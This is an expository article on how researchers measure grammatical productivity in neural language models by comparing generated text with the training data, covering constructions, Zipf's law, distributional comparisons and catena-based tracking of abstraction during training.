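# Measuring grammatical productivity in neural language models by comparison with their training data

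## What does it mean to use a grammatical pattern productively?

Grammatical productivity is the ability to use a grammatical pattern with words one has not encountered in that pattern before. Linguists have studied it mainly in children, who within a few years of birth say things that nobody has ever said to them. Neural language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, now also write fluent text, and researchers ask whether their well-formed phrases come from a grasp of the pattern or from memorized phrases.

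A child who says "the dog" on Monday and "a dog" on Tuesday may not be using a grammatical pattern productively. An adult would explain both phrases with a general rule. English has a small class of words called determiners, which includes "the" and "a", and a very large class of nouns, and a determiner followed by a noun makes a noun phrase. But the child could produce both phrases just by remembering them. The difference shows only when a word is new. Meylan, Frank and colleagues use the invented noun "blicket" as an example in *The emergence of an abstract grammatical category in children’s early speech*. An adult who hears "a blicket" for the first time can immediately say "the blicket", while a child who has only memorized the two dog phrases cannot.

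### Constructions, slots and lexicalisation

The child may lack a construction that the adult has. A construction is a pattern of form paired with a meaning or use. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, count as constructions single words, fixed idioms such as "jump the shark", patterns with some fixed words such as "X is the new Y", and sentence types with no fixed words, such as the double-object pattern of "she gave him a book". A slot is a position in a construction that different words can fill, so "X is the new Y" has two slots.

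Constructions therefore differ in lexicalisation, which is how far a pattern depends on particular words. "The dog" is fully lexicalised. "The NOUN" is partly lexicalised because it has a slot in place of the noun. "DETERMINER NOUN" has slots in both positions, so it contains no particular word.

| Pattern | Lexicalisation | What a speaker could say with this pattern alone |
|---|---|---|
| "the dog" | full | "the dog" |
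| "the NOUN" | partial | "the" with any noun |
| "DETERMINER NOUN" | none | any determiner with any noun |

A child who says "the dog" and "a dog" might know two separate phrases, the general pattern "DETERMINER NOUN", or, as in the middle row, two unconnected half-open patterns, "the NOUN" and "a NOUN". A child with only the half-open patterns could use familiar nouns freely in both, but on hearing "a blicket" would not know that "the blicket" is also possible. The general pattern provides that link. Pannitto and Herbelot (2023), in *CALaMo*, call a concrete pattern and its more abstract counterpart an abstraction chain, and they look for such chains in text using catenae, groups of words connected by a sentence's grammatical structure.

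Counting patterns in a text requires distinguishing types from tokens. A type is a distinct word or combination, and a token is one occurrence of it. "The dog saw the cat and the dog ran" contains three determiner-noun tokens but only two types, "the dog" and "the cat".

Productive use also has limits, and a learner who extended every pattern to every word would not sound like a speaker of English. Weissweiler and colleagues point out that "Semiconductor chips are the new oil" is fine but "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense, although both fill the slots with nouns. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) discusses both extensions that speakers accept and extensions they reject. English normally reserves "a" for things that come in units, but listeners take "a water" to mean a portion of water. "The asleep cat" sounds wrong to most speakers,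 even though its meaning is clear and "the sleeping cat" is fine.

### What a neural language model learns

A neural language model is a program that learns to predict words by training on a body of text, or corpus, called its training data. It is a network with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, which start out random. At each position in the text, the network computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary (whole words or pieces of words). The training procedure then shifts the settings slightly to give the word that appears there a higher probability next time. This step repeats over millions or billions of words. Many models predict the next word from the words before it, while others predict a hidden word from the words on both sides.

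A trained next-word model can generate text. It computes probabilities for the first word, a decoding method picks one, and the model computes probabilities for the next word. It can also assign a probability to a sentence someone else wrote, by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a sentence, "dog" 0.002 after "the", and "barked" 0.01 after "the dog". "The dog barked" then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.01, or one in a million. A researcher can therefore compare the probabilities of "the blicket" and "blicket the" without waiting for the model to generate either.

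Training adjusts a neural language model to predict text better, without giving it grammatical rules or a list of phrases to memorise. Recording that "dog" often follows "the" improves prediction, and so does grouping "dog" with "cat", "kennel" and thousands of other words that appear in similar places. A correct phrase could come from either. Asking the model which it used is little help because, as Futrell and Mahowald (2026) observe in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a model may use quite different mechanisms to answer questions about grammar than to produce ordinary text.

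### Four explanations of a correct phrase

Suppose that a model writes "The vet examined a ferret". The sentence is well formed, and at least four explanations are open:

1. Copying. The whole phrase stood in the training data, and the model reproduced it.
2. Reuse of stored pairs. The sentence is new, but "examined a" and "a ferret" both occur in the training data, and the model joined pieces that it had met.
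3. Analogy. The training data contain "the ferret" but never "a ferret". They do contain "a hamster" and "a rabbit", and "ferret" occurs in much the same surroundings as those words, so the model extends to it what it has learned about them.
4. An abstract category. The network has something that works as a class of nouns, "ferret" belongs to it, and "DETERMINER NOUN" applies to every member of the class, whichever other words that member resembles.

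Extending a pattern by analogy and extending it through an abstract category both count as productivity, because the definition requires a word that is new to the pattern but doesn't specify how the speaker extended it. Copying and pair reuse don't count, because they rest entirely on what Meylan and colleagues call direct experience with the combination.

If the training data are open, a search of the whole corpus can show whether the model could have copied a long phrase. Reuse of word pairs is harder to test. Finding "a ferret" in the training data does not prove that the model relied on the stored pair. A model with a perfect category of nouns would also write "a ferret", and most of the pairs it wrote would also be attested, meaning that they occur in the training data. Only an unattested pair is evidence against reuse, and even then the model may have formed it by analogy with pairs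 it had seen.

Analogy and categories are the hardest explanations to tell apart. In principle, a model that works by analogy should do worse on a noun that resembles few others, whereas a model that applies a rule to a category should treat all nouns alike. But this test assumes that abstract knowledge takes the form of a rule. Weissweiler and colleagues argue that it mostly does not, because constructions are abstract but still sensitive to similarity and frequency. If they are right, an effect of similarity does not show that abstraction is missing. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, mention two earlier studies of neural models that reached an intermediate view, in which stored examples encode abstractions. Existing tests differ in which of the four explanations they can rule out.

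### Zipf's law and the rarity of combinations

Ordinary text is a poor place to tell these explanations apart, and the reason is a regularity in how often words occur. Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, states that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank in the frequency list. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf’s law*, writes it as frequency = C / rank, where C depends on the text. For a sample of determiner-noun phrases, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, fill in the constant. If the sample has S tokens and N different nouns, the noun of rank r should occur about

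S / (r × H_N) times, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

For 100 nouns, H_N is about 5.19. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the most common noun should therefore occur about 193 times, the second 96 times, the tenth 19 times and the hundredth twice. The ten most common nouns account for more than half of the tokens, and the fifty least common account for about 133, an average of fewer than three each.

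Real text follows Zipf's law only approximately. According to *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*, the most common words occur less often than the law predicts. But the distribution is still heavily skewed, and the same paper reports that 0.3% of English word types account for half of all tokens.

Combinations are sparser still, because the rarity of one word multiplies the rarity of the other. With 100 adjectives and 100 nouns, there are 10,000 possible pairs. If each set follows Zipf's law and, for simplicity, any adjective is equally likely to go with any noun, then in a sample of 1,000 adjective-noun tokens the most common adjective should occur with the most common noun about 37 times. The tenth adjective should occur with the tenth noun 0.37 times, so that pair will probably be missing. Only 142 of the 10,000 pairs have an expected count of one or more. A bigger corpus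 fills some of the gaps, but it also adds new rare words that are missing from most of their possible pairs. Many of the missing pairs are good English.

So a learner with an excellent memory and no grammar could handle much of everyday language without a mistake, because a small number of frequent combinations makes up so much of it. A speaker with a complete grammar also leaves most combinations unused, so a small sample makes their grammar look more limited than it is. In the example above, fifty nouns have two or three tokens apiece. Nouns also tend to occur more often with one determiner than the other (Vázquez Martínez and Yang give "bathroom", which mostly takes "the", and "bath", which more often takes "a"), so many of the fifty will appear with only one determiner, whatever the speaker knows. Yang (2010), in *Who's Afraid of George Kingsley Zipf?*, used this to criticise much earlier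 work on child language, arguing that the claim that children rely on memorised phrases lacked adequate statistical support.

### Two expectations about how productivity develops

That criticism is part of a long disagreement. Generative linguists, in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, describe adult knowledge as a system of rules over categories, and many of them expect adult-like categories to guide children from their earliest observable speech. On this view, children's mistakes and gaps come from small vocabularies, limited memory and similar limits. Jian and Manning cite some of the evidence for early abstraction. Young children can partly work out what an unknown verb means from the structure of its sentence, and they say things like "you can't happy me", which they are unlikely to have copied from an adult.

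Usage-based linguists expect the reverse order. Tomasello, in *The item-based nature of children’s early syntactic development*, holds that most early language is organised around particular words, and that children build abstract constructions from this material gradually and piecemeal. Bonial and colleagues give the example of "Want X". A child first uses it to ask for more of some food or drink, later for toys and other things, and only after further steps arrives at something like a general verb phrase. As evidence, usage-based linguists point out that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and in the structures they have heard it with. *Developing constructions* argues that speakers keep detailed knowledge of particular expressions and their frequencies even after they form abstractions, and that they also need schematic knowledge because they can produce novel utterances.

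Meylan and colleagues set out how productivity should change with age under each of the two positions. If children are fully productive from the start, measured productivity should begin above zero and stay roughly level, whereas if abstraction is gradual, it should begin near zero and rise. Most of the debate has been about English determiners, and whether children who use few nouns with both "the" and "a" are repeating memorised phrases or have produced too small a sample to show productive use.

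Language models matter to this argument because they start with no grammar and end up producing grammatical text. Pannitto and Herbelot regard them as a natural testbed for usage-based theory because neural networks are general-purpose pattern learners. Futrell and Mahowald agree that the models' success already supports usage-based theory, but they write that it would be a striking victory for generativism if a learner with so little built in turned out to have arrived at the structures that generative linguists posit. Some generative linguists reject the whole comparison because they think a probabilistic model of word strings cannot have the kind of hierarchical system that people have. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical, and that a learner trained on strings can represent more than strings.

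Jian and Manning report a result that doesn't fully support either camp. They followed GPT-2, a language model from 2019, through several hundred checkpoints (copies saved during training) and compared its predictions after verbs of giving, such as "sell", with those after verbs of motion, such as "walk". The predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 training steps before they began to differ among verbs within a class. In the only other pair of classes they compared, verbs like "speak" (with someone) and verbs like "spray" (something with paint), class and individual differences appeared together. The early abstraction in the first pair is what a generative linguist might hope for, but the model formed its classes from text alone. The evidence comes from one small model trained on English, and it shows a possible route to grammar that children may or may not take.

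A model's training data can also give researchers a complete record of what the learner was exposed to, which they don't have for any child. The densest recordings in the study by Meylan and colleagues cover nearly 70% of one child's waking hours between the ages of 9 and 25 months, and transcribers had worked through only part of them. For most children studied, researchers have about an hour of recordings a week. When a model's developers publish its training corpus, a researcher can search all of it for "a ferret". Developers of the most capable models generally don't release their training data, so such searches are possible mainly for smaller models and the minority of larger ones with open data.

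## Does text that matches the training distribution show that a model has learned grammar?

When a model's training corpus is open, researchers can do more than look up single phrases such as "a ferret". They can also compare how often each grammatical pattern occurs in the corpus and in text the model generates, which is called a distributional comparison. This seems a natural test of grammar, since a model that has learned the patterns of its source should use them about as often as the source does. *Recurrent babbling* (Pannitto and Herbelot, 2020) introduced the method for constructions.

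### Babbling from three corpora

Pannitto and Herbelot wanted to train a network on roughly the kind and amount of language that a child hears. They cite one estimate that children hear 10 to 30 million words by the age of three, depending on the family. A well-known earlier experiment had trained a network on 90 million words of Wikipedia. They used much less, about 3 million tokens from each of three sources: speech addressed to children, from the CHILDES archive of recorded conversations; subtitles of films and television programmes rated suitable for children; and Simple English Wikipedia.

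Pannitto and Herbelot trained a separate LSTM (long short-term memory network) on each corpus. LSTMs are a kind of neural network that was common before the transformer, the design behind current chatbots. These LSTMs worked one character at a time, so they had to learn the spelling of words as well as their order. Pannitto and Herbelot saved a checkpoint every five epochs (passes through the training text) and had each checkpoint generate about as much text as the corpus contained. They called this output babbling, and its quality varies. The best model for child-directed speech produced "if I put it down for a snack", the subtitle model produced "some of horases are here down", and the Wikipedia model produced a sentence that begins "She is a former municipality in the center of an arrondissement".

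They then ran the same parser, a program that labels the grammatical structure of sentences, on the training text and the babbling. They extracted catenae from both, ranging from fixed phrases to purely grammatical patterns such as a subject with its verb.

To compare the two sets of patterns they used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the counts and looks only at their order. Rank the patterns in each text from most to least frequent. If every pattern holds the same place in both rankings, the correlation is 1. If the places have nothing to do with each other, it is about 0, and if one ranking is the other upside down, it is −1. With n patterns and no ties, the formula is

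ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pattern's two ranks and Σd² adds up the squares of those differences. Because only order matters, a model could use its favourite pattern twice as often as the corpus does and still score 1.

Over the top 10,000 patterns, the average correlation was 0.935 for child-directed speech, 0.929 for subtitles and 0.917 for Simple Wikipedia. These averages include correlations between checkpoints as well as correlations between checkpoints and their training text, but the correlations between the best models and their own training text were among the highest.

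Correlations between different corpora were much lower. Of all the patterns in the lists for child-directed speech and subtitles, more than half were in both, even with a million patterns per list. For child-directed speech and Simple Wikipedia, the shared portion was about 13%. So a network trained on speech to children had learned patterns specific to that kind of speech, not just patterns of English in general.

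Child-directed speech probably came out highest because it is so repetitive, as Pannitto and Herbelot suggest. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in English samples of 4.3 million tokens each, the number of different three-word sequences was 27.5% of the total in CHILDES and 68.2% in ordinary Wikipedia. A model needs fewer patterns to cover a repetitive text, and the counts of those patterns are steadier.

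Pannitto and Herbelot concluded that the network had learned statistical regularities at the level of grammatical patterns and could use them productively to generate new language. The correlations support the claim about regularities but give much weaker support to the claim about productive use.

### A program that only repeats sentences

A program that learns nothing can still produce text that matches the training distribution. One such program stores the training corpus and, when asked for text, outputs stored sentences chosen at random. It has no categories such as noun or determiner, and it will never write "a ferret" if the corpus lacks that phrase. Yet every pattern in the corpus, from fixed phrases to abstract templates, will appear in its output in nearly the right proportion, with differences due only to chance. If the occurrences are independent, a pattern with an expected count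 of 1,000 will typically be off by about 32, and one with an expected count of 10 by about 3. When patterns are ranked by frequency, the top of the ranking therefore hardly changes, and some neighbours near the bottom swap places.

The counts in the following table are invented for illustration. The training text contains "the ferret" but never "a ferret". The repeating program picks stored sentences. The generalising program has learned that nouns used with "the" can also be used with "a". The last column is for a person with a perfect command of English who keeps ferrets and often writes about them.

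| Pattern | Training text | Repeating program | Generalising program | Ferret keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DETERMINER NOUN" | 100 | 97 | 102 | 98 |
| "the NOUN" | 60 | 57 | 58 | 40 |
| "a NOUN" | 30 | 31 | 33 | 45 |
| "the dog" | 12 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| "a dog" | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| "the ferret" | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| "a ferret" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Rank correlation with training text | | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

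The repeating program gets a perfect score, while the ferret keeper scores worst despite knowing more English than either program. The generalising program scores slightly lower than the repeating program because "the ferret" and "a ferret" have changed places. Each of the two patterns is one rank off, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/336, or 0.96. If the researcher takes the list of patterns from the training text alone, the last row drops out and the generalising program also scores 1.00. So the test either leaves out the only example of productivity in the table or lowers the score for it.

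Researchers who build image generators have met the same problem in practice. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) analyses more than 11,000 submissions to a public competition and finds that copying the training images correlated strongly with good scores on the two most popular measures of image quality. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) proposes, as a minimum standard, that a model is useful only if its output is closer to the true distribution (all the images that the source could have supplied) than the training set is. A program that repeats its training set fails this standard because its output is no closer to the true distribution than the training set is.

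The same standard would work for grammar, with held-out text (human text from the same source that the model has not trained on) standing in for the true distribution. The test would be whether the model's output matches the held-out text's ranking of patterns more closely than the training text does. Pannitto and Herbelot set aside a tenth of each corpus for testing, but their frequency analysis does not include this comparison. The comparison would also have helped show whether a match closer than their correlation of 0.935 is possible, since two samples of human speech from CHILDES would not correlate perfectly either.

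The correlations do rule out some possibilities. A model that had learned which words are common and combined them at random would get the frequencies of grammatical patterns badly wrong. So would a model that kept repeating a few safe phrases, a common failure in language models. The gap between corpora shows that the networks did not all learn the same general-purpose English.

The networks also did not simply repeat sentences. "Horases" is unlikely to be in the subtitles, and no encyclopedia entry describes a woman as a former municipality. But the sentence about the woman reads like the start of a biography joined to the middle of an article about a French town, which is what reusing stored pieces would produce. The frequency of "DETERMINER NOUN" in the babbling would be close to its frequency in the training data whether the networks had learned grammar or were reusing stored pieces.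 Pannitto and Herbelot's other analysis, which tracks how the uses of concrete and abstract patterns diverge during training, tests abstraction more directly.

A network doesn't always reproduce the patterns in its training data. In CALaMo, Pannitto and Herbelot trained ten LSTMs, each on a different random sample of a million words from CHILDES. Of the 11,051 patterns present in all ten samples, 9,086 appeared in the output of all ten networks. The other 1,965, about 18%, were missing from the output of at least one network.

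### Word statistics and decoding methods

Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, asked whether generated text has the same statistical tendencies as human text, including how often each word occurs, how long the texts are, how many different words they contain, and what share of the words are stopwords (very common words such as "that" and "so"). They trained four neural models on English Wikipedia (two transformers, an LSTM and a convolutional network). They also built a trigram model, a simple model similar to the imaginary repeating program. It picks each word from those that followed the same two words in the training data, in proportion to how often they did, so every three-word sequence it generates occurs in that data.

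Meister and Cotterell compared a million texts from each model with a million held-out human texts. They ran a hypothesis test for each tendency, measuring the distance between the two samples and calculating how probable so large a distance would be if both came from the same distribution. They rejected that assumption for practically every model and tendency. They had expected this, because even a trivial difference is statistically significant with samples this large. The models differ in the size of the distance, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1.

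| Distance from held-out text | Transformer | LSTM | Trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, random sampling | 0.0069 | 0.0034 | 0.0029 |
| Share of stopwords, random sampling | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.126 |
| Text length, random sampling | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.093 |
| Text length, beam sampling | 0.481 | 0.516 | 0.214 |

Under random sampling, the trigram model matched word frequencies better than any neural network did, since it read its probabilities straight off the training data. A model that can only recombine stored three-word pieces can therefore do well on this measure. The trigram model did much worse on stopwords and length, which depend on keeping track of a text for longer than two words, so measures that cover longer stretches of text are harder to match with stored fragments. Pannitto and Herbelot's patterns had up to five elements, which makes their match more impressive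 than a match on word frequencies would be, though the most frequent patterns are mostly short.

The LSTM was the worst of the four models at predicting held-out text, yet under random sampling it came closest to human text on length, stopwords and symbols. Its perplexity, the usual measure of prediction (lower is better), was 49.3, compared with 23.5 for the better transformer. The transformers did best on the number of different words per text, but they fell behind as texts got longer, which fits the observation that models of that period tended to repeat themselves.

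The decoding method changed the results even more, though it changed neither the network nor what the network had learned of English. Random sampling draws each word according to the model's probabilities. Nucleus sampling first discards the improbable words and draws from the rest. Beam sampling extends several candidate texts at once, five in these experiments, and keeps the most probable. With beam sampling, the distance in text length rose to about 0.5 for all the neural models, which means that for some length, the shares of generated and human texts shorter than that length differed by about 50 percentage points. Nucleus sampling often brought the output closest to human text, especially in the number of different words, but random sampling came closer in word frequencies.

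Meister and Cotterell also tried Zipf's law as a measure, but it worked poorly. The trigram model with beam sampling produced the worst text, yet its output was the closest to a Zipf curve, at a distance of 0.119, compared with 0.148 for held-out human text.

### Regenerating encyclopedia, news and forum text

Meister and Cotterell's models were trained only on Wikipedia. Larger models rarely have open training data, so researchers usually have to compare their output with a chosen reference text. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, used three kinds of text often found in training data: Wikipedia articles, news articles, and answers from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), an online forum where people explain things in simple terms. They tested five models from the Llama and Mistral families, with most results from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They gave a model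 the first 256 words of a Wikipedia article, or the first 180 of a news article, and asked it to write the rest. For ELI5, they gave it only the question. This keeps the topics of the human and generated text roughly the same, so a difference in grammar is less likely to come from a difference in subject.

They then measured five properties. One was reading level, which depends on word and sentence length. The other four came from parsing each sentence: the number of different grammatical relations, the number of different phrase types, how deeply phrases nest, and how far the structure departs from the usual English pattern of branching mostly to the right. "That she had left surprised him" departs from that pattern because a whole clause comes before the main verb.

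Three differences recurred. The average shifted, the spread narrowed, and where the human texts had a long tail of unusually complex sentences, the tail often shrank. The narrowing was the most consistent. Across three kinds of text and five measures, Llama's spread was smaller in fourteen of fifteen comparisons, the exception being depth of nesting in the forum answers. The average shifted in both directions. Llama's Wikipedia articles were mostly more complex than the originals, while its forum answers matched the originals or were simpler on several measures. Ju and colleagues interpret these shifts as overshooting, meaning that the models can distinguish the domains but exaggerate what is typical of each.

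Reading level varied less in Llama 2's articles than in human ones, especially in news. Human Wikipedia articles averaged a US school grade of 10.8 with a standard deviation of 2.7, against 12.4 and 2.1 for Llama 2. For news, the averages were almost the same (12.6 for people and 12.7 for Llama 2), but the standard deviation was 8.2 for people and 2.1 for Llama 2. A few badly formatted articles could have inflated the human spread for news, because Ju and colleagues computed reading level without the cleaning they applied before the other measures. The narrowing in the parsed sentences does not have this problem, and it remained when they repeated part of the analysis without cleaning.

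Ju and colleagues suggest that the models may be simplifying, and may fail to capture rare structures or rare combinations of structures. If so, the absence of these structures would count against productivity, since a learner cannot produce them by repeating common phrases. But generated text shows only what a model wrote, and a model may be able to write "That she had left surprised him" without ever doing so.

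### Other sources of a mismatch

Prompting is one such reason. Ju and colleagues asked for a "well-structured and informative" Wikipedia-style article of at least 700 words. Llama 2's articles averaged 821 words, compared with 442 for the originals, and contained value judgments and concluding paragraphs that Wikipedia articles don't have. For the forum, they asked for at least 100 words, and the models wrote between 190 and 310 on average, while the human texts ran to more than 1,000. A longer article has room for different sentences, and a conclusion in the style of a school essay uses different grammar from an encyclopedia entry.

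Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, isolated the effect of the prompt more cleanly. They had models continue the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English, and scored the continuations on dimensions of style that linguists derive from dozens of grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and pronouns. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short request to continue the text in the same style, and with ChatGPT's long default instructions. With the long instructions, its style was closer to that of the newer GPT-4 models than to its own style with the short request.

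Later training also changes the distribution of a model's text. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, which is called instruction tuning, and often on people's ratings of its answers. All the models in *Domain Regeneration* were instruction-tuned. In Milička and colleagues' English tests, base models often came closer to human style than tuned ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best. Its distance from the human continuation was comparable to the distance between the first and second parts of the human texts, which is about as good a match as one can ask for. A correlation alone has no such reference point. The instruction-tuned version of the same model missed the style of some texts completely.

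Generated text can overuse particular phrases and constructions. In the English part of *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a collection of generated text, "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words. The phrase does not occur in the human corpus that the models were continuing, and it is rare or absent in the output of base models. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), summarizing work by Reinhart and colleagues, reports that instruction-tuned models use present participial clauses ("killing all on board") at two to five times the human rate. A model that overuses a construction plainly has it, so an abnormally high frequency is not a sign of missing grammar.

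Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles and measured how evenly each set of texts used the constructions of a large hand-built English grammar. Human journalists showed the most variety, followed by base models from 2023 and then newer instruction-tuned models. Tuning is not the only difference between the two sets of models, since the newer ones also belong to a later generation and were told to write as a professional journalist, while the older ones simply continued a text. Gude and colleagues think that the newer models leave out names, dates and measurements to reduce the risk of factual errors, which would explain part of the loss of grammatical variety because certain constructions go with those details.

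*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measures how many grammatical rules a reply in a conversation shares with the turn before it. Base models were at or near the human level, and every instruction-tuned model was above it. But when the researchers swapped the preceding turn for an unrelated one, the overlap changed less for the tuned models than for the base models. Much of the extra overlap therefore probably came from structures that tuned models use in most replies, whatever the other speaker has said.

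Results on decoding are less consistent. Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, although GPT-3.5 Turbo in one mode matched human style very well at a temperature of 1 and very badly at 0. Meister and Cotterell found large effects, but these came mainly from beam sampling, a different procedure, and they used smaller models and different measures. Ju and colleagues used a temperature of 1 throughout. They expect that a lower temperature would reduce variety further, but they did not test this, and they leave open how temperature affects the long tail. Decoding also affects how many new combinations a model produces, and therefore any count of novelty.

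Even for a model given no instructions or later training, a mismatch with the corpus would be hard to interpret, because many people wrote the corpus. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) used the same hand-built grammar to analyse news text from six base models. The models' overall construction frequencies were 98% to 100% similar to those of the *New York Times*, though human and generated text still formed separate groups. Because there were only nine sets of texts, no difference in the frequency of an individual construction stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Meister and Cotterell, with a million texts per model, had found almost every difference significant.

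Zamaraeva and colleagues then compared twelve individual *New York Times* writers with one another and with the models. The writers differed more from each other than from the models, and the models hardly differed from each other. Each of those journalists has a full command of English grammar, yet each would match the newspaper's overall distribution less well than a program that picked sentences at random from the archive.

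## What do partly lexicalised patterns reveal about abstraction?

A distributional comparison counts each pattern separately, so it does not show how patterns relate. A network may produce the right number of "a NOUN" phrases because it has a general pattern, or because "a minute", "a dog" and several hundred other phrases add up to that number. Pannitto and Herbelot therefore ran a second test on the LSTM trained on child-directed speech. They paired concrete phrases with more abstract patterns that cover them, such as "a minute" with "a NOUN", and measured how far the two diverged in use during training.

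### Catenae

The test needs patterns that mix fixed words with open slots, and many of these patterns are not phrases in the traditional sense. The idiom "the cat got Mary's tongue" has a fixed part, "the cat got … tongue", and a slot for the owner. In a 2023 doctoral thesis that reports the same experiments at greater length, Pannitto traces the idea of the catena to work on idioms like this one.

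Catenae are defined on a dependency tree, a diagram in which every word of a sentence except one hangs from another word. In "Mary had a little lamb", "Mary" and "lamb" hang from "had", while "a" and "little" hang from "lamb". A catena is a single word, or a group of words that connect to each other in the tree without passing through a word outside the group. "Mary had lamb" is a catena even though its words are not all adjacent in the sentence, but "a little" is not, because its two words connect only through "lamb".

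The more traditional unit, the constituent, consists of a word and everything below it in the tree. "Mary had a little lamb" has five constituents: "Mary", "a", "little", "a little lamb" and the whole sentence. Pannitto and Herbelot list sixteen catenae for it, but they leave out "had a little lamb", which also fits the definition, making seventeen in total.

Partly lexicalised patterns come from describing each word of a catena as the word itself, its part of speech, or its grammatical relation to the word above it. The catena "a lamb" produces 3 × 3 = 9 patterns, including "a lamb", "a NOUN", "DETERMINER lamb" and "DETERMINER NOUN". A catena of three words produces 27, and one of five words produces 243. This short sentence yields 630 patterns of two or more elements.

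Most of these are of no interest, so Pannitto and Herbelot scored each pattern with a version of mutual information, which measures how strongly its elements go together:

MI(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁, …, xₙ) × log₂ [ p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)) ]

Here f is the pattern's frequency and p is a probability estimated from the counts. The fraction compares how often the elements occur together with how often they would by chance. In the child-directed corpus, "DETERMINER NOUN" occurs about 190,000 times and scores about 552,000. Dividing the score by the frequency gives a logarithm of 2.9, so the pattern is about 7.5 times as common as expected by chance.

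Multiplying by f favours frequent patterns. A pattern that occurs 1,000 times, at twice the chance rate, scores 1,000, while one that occurs 10 times, at about a thousand times the chance rate, scores only 100. The highest-scoring patterns are therefore mostly ones that occur very often in the training data.

### Following a pair of patterns through training

The test proceeds in five steps:

1. A program extracts the catenae from the network's babbling at seven checkpoints, from epoch 5 to epoch 35.
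2. For each catena of two or three elements, the program counts how often every other such catena occurs in the same sentence. This list of counts is the catena's vector, a rough record of how the network uses it.
3. The program replaces each count with a number that shows how far the count exceeds chance, using zero for anything below chance. It then compresses each vector to 300 numbers.
4. For each pair, such as "a minute" and "a NOUN", it computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. For vectors a and b this is Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²). The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they have nothing in common.
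5. The similarity at epoch 5 minus the similarity at epoch 35 is the pair's distributional shift.

An invented example with only three contexts shows why the similarity might fall. Suppose "a minute" occurs 8 times with "wait", once with "there's" and once with "I want". Early in training, most of the network's "a NOUN" phrases are "a minute", so the counts for "a NOUN" are 9, 2 and 1, and the similarity is almost 1. Later the network also produces "there's a dog" and "I want a biscuit". The counts become 9, 12 and 10, and the similarity falls to 0.64.

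Pannitto and Herbelot interpret a fall of this kind as growing productivity, because the abstract pattern now has uses that the concrete phrase lacks. They interpret a rise as the network correcting an overgeneralisation by partly abandoning an abstract pattern it had used too freely. The idea comes from usage-based linguistics. The linguist Adele Goldberg argues, for instance, that the double-object pattern gets its meaning from its strong association with "give" in speech to children, and that it keeps part of that meaning when speakers extend it to other verbs.

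The similarity between "a minute" and "a NOUN" fell at every checkpoint: 0.71, 0.51, 0.44, 0.39, 0.38, 0.37 and 0.34. The similarity between "can get" and a pattern that combines "can" with an adverbial clause rose from 0.24 to 0.52, with a dip in between.

The series for "a minute" is an extreme case, with a shift of 0.37 compared with an average of 0.13 over all the concrete phrases that "a NOUN" covers. Three of the twelve concrete patterns with the largest average shifts contain the word "minute", probably because of stock phrases such as "wait a minute".

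### A closer fit to the corpus

Pannitto and Herbelot also computed the similarities in the training corpus. The table below gives all eight pairs they print as examples. Capitals mark parts of speech and italics mark grammatical relations, where *root* is the word on which the rest of the sentence depends.

| Concrete pattern | More abstract pattern | Corpus | Epoch 5 | Epoch 35 | Distance from corpus, epoch 5 → 35 |
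|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a minute | a NOUN | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.43 → 0.06 |
| a minute | a *root* | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.36 → 0.07 |
| you VERB it | PRONOUN *root* *expletive* | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.36 → 0.11 |
| you VERB you | you VERB *indirect object* | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.15 |
| we can VERB | PRONOUN can *root* | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.06 |
| go VERB *object* | VERB *conjunct* *object* | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.08 → 0.08 |
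| AUXILIARY hungry | *copula* *conjunct* | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.09 |
| can get | can *adverbial clause* | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.31 → 0.03 |

In seven of the eight pairs, the similarity ended closer to the corpus value than it started. In the eighth, it went from 0.08 below the corpus value to 0.08 above it. The average distance from the corpus value fell from 0.32 to 0.08. The five similarities that started above the corpus value fell, and the three that started below it rose.

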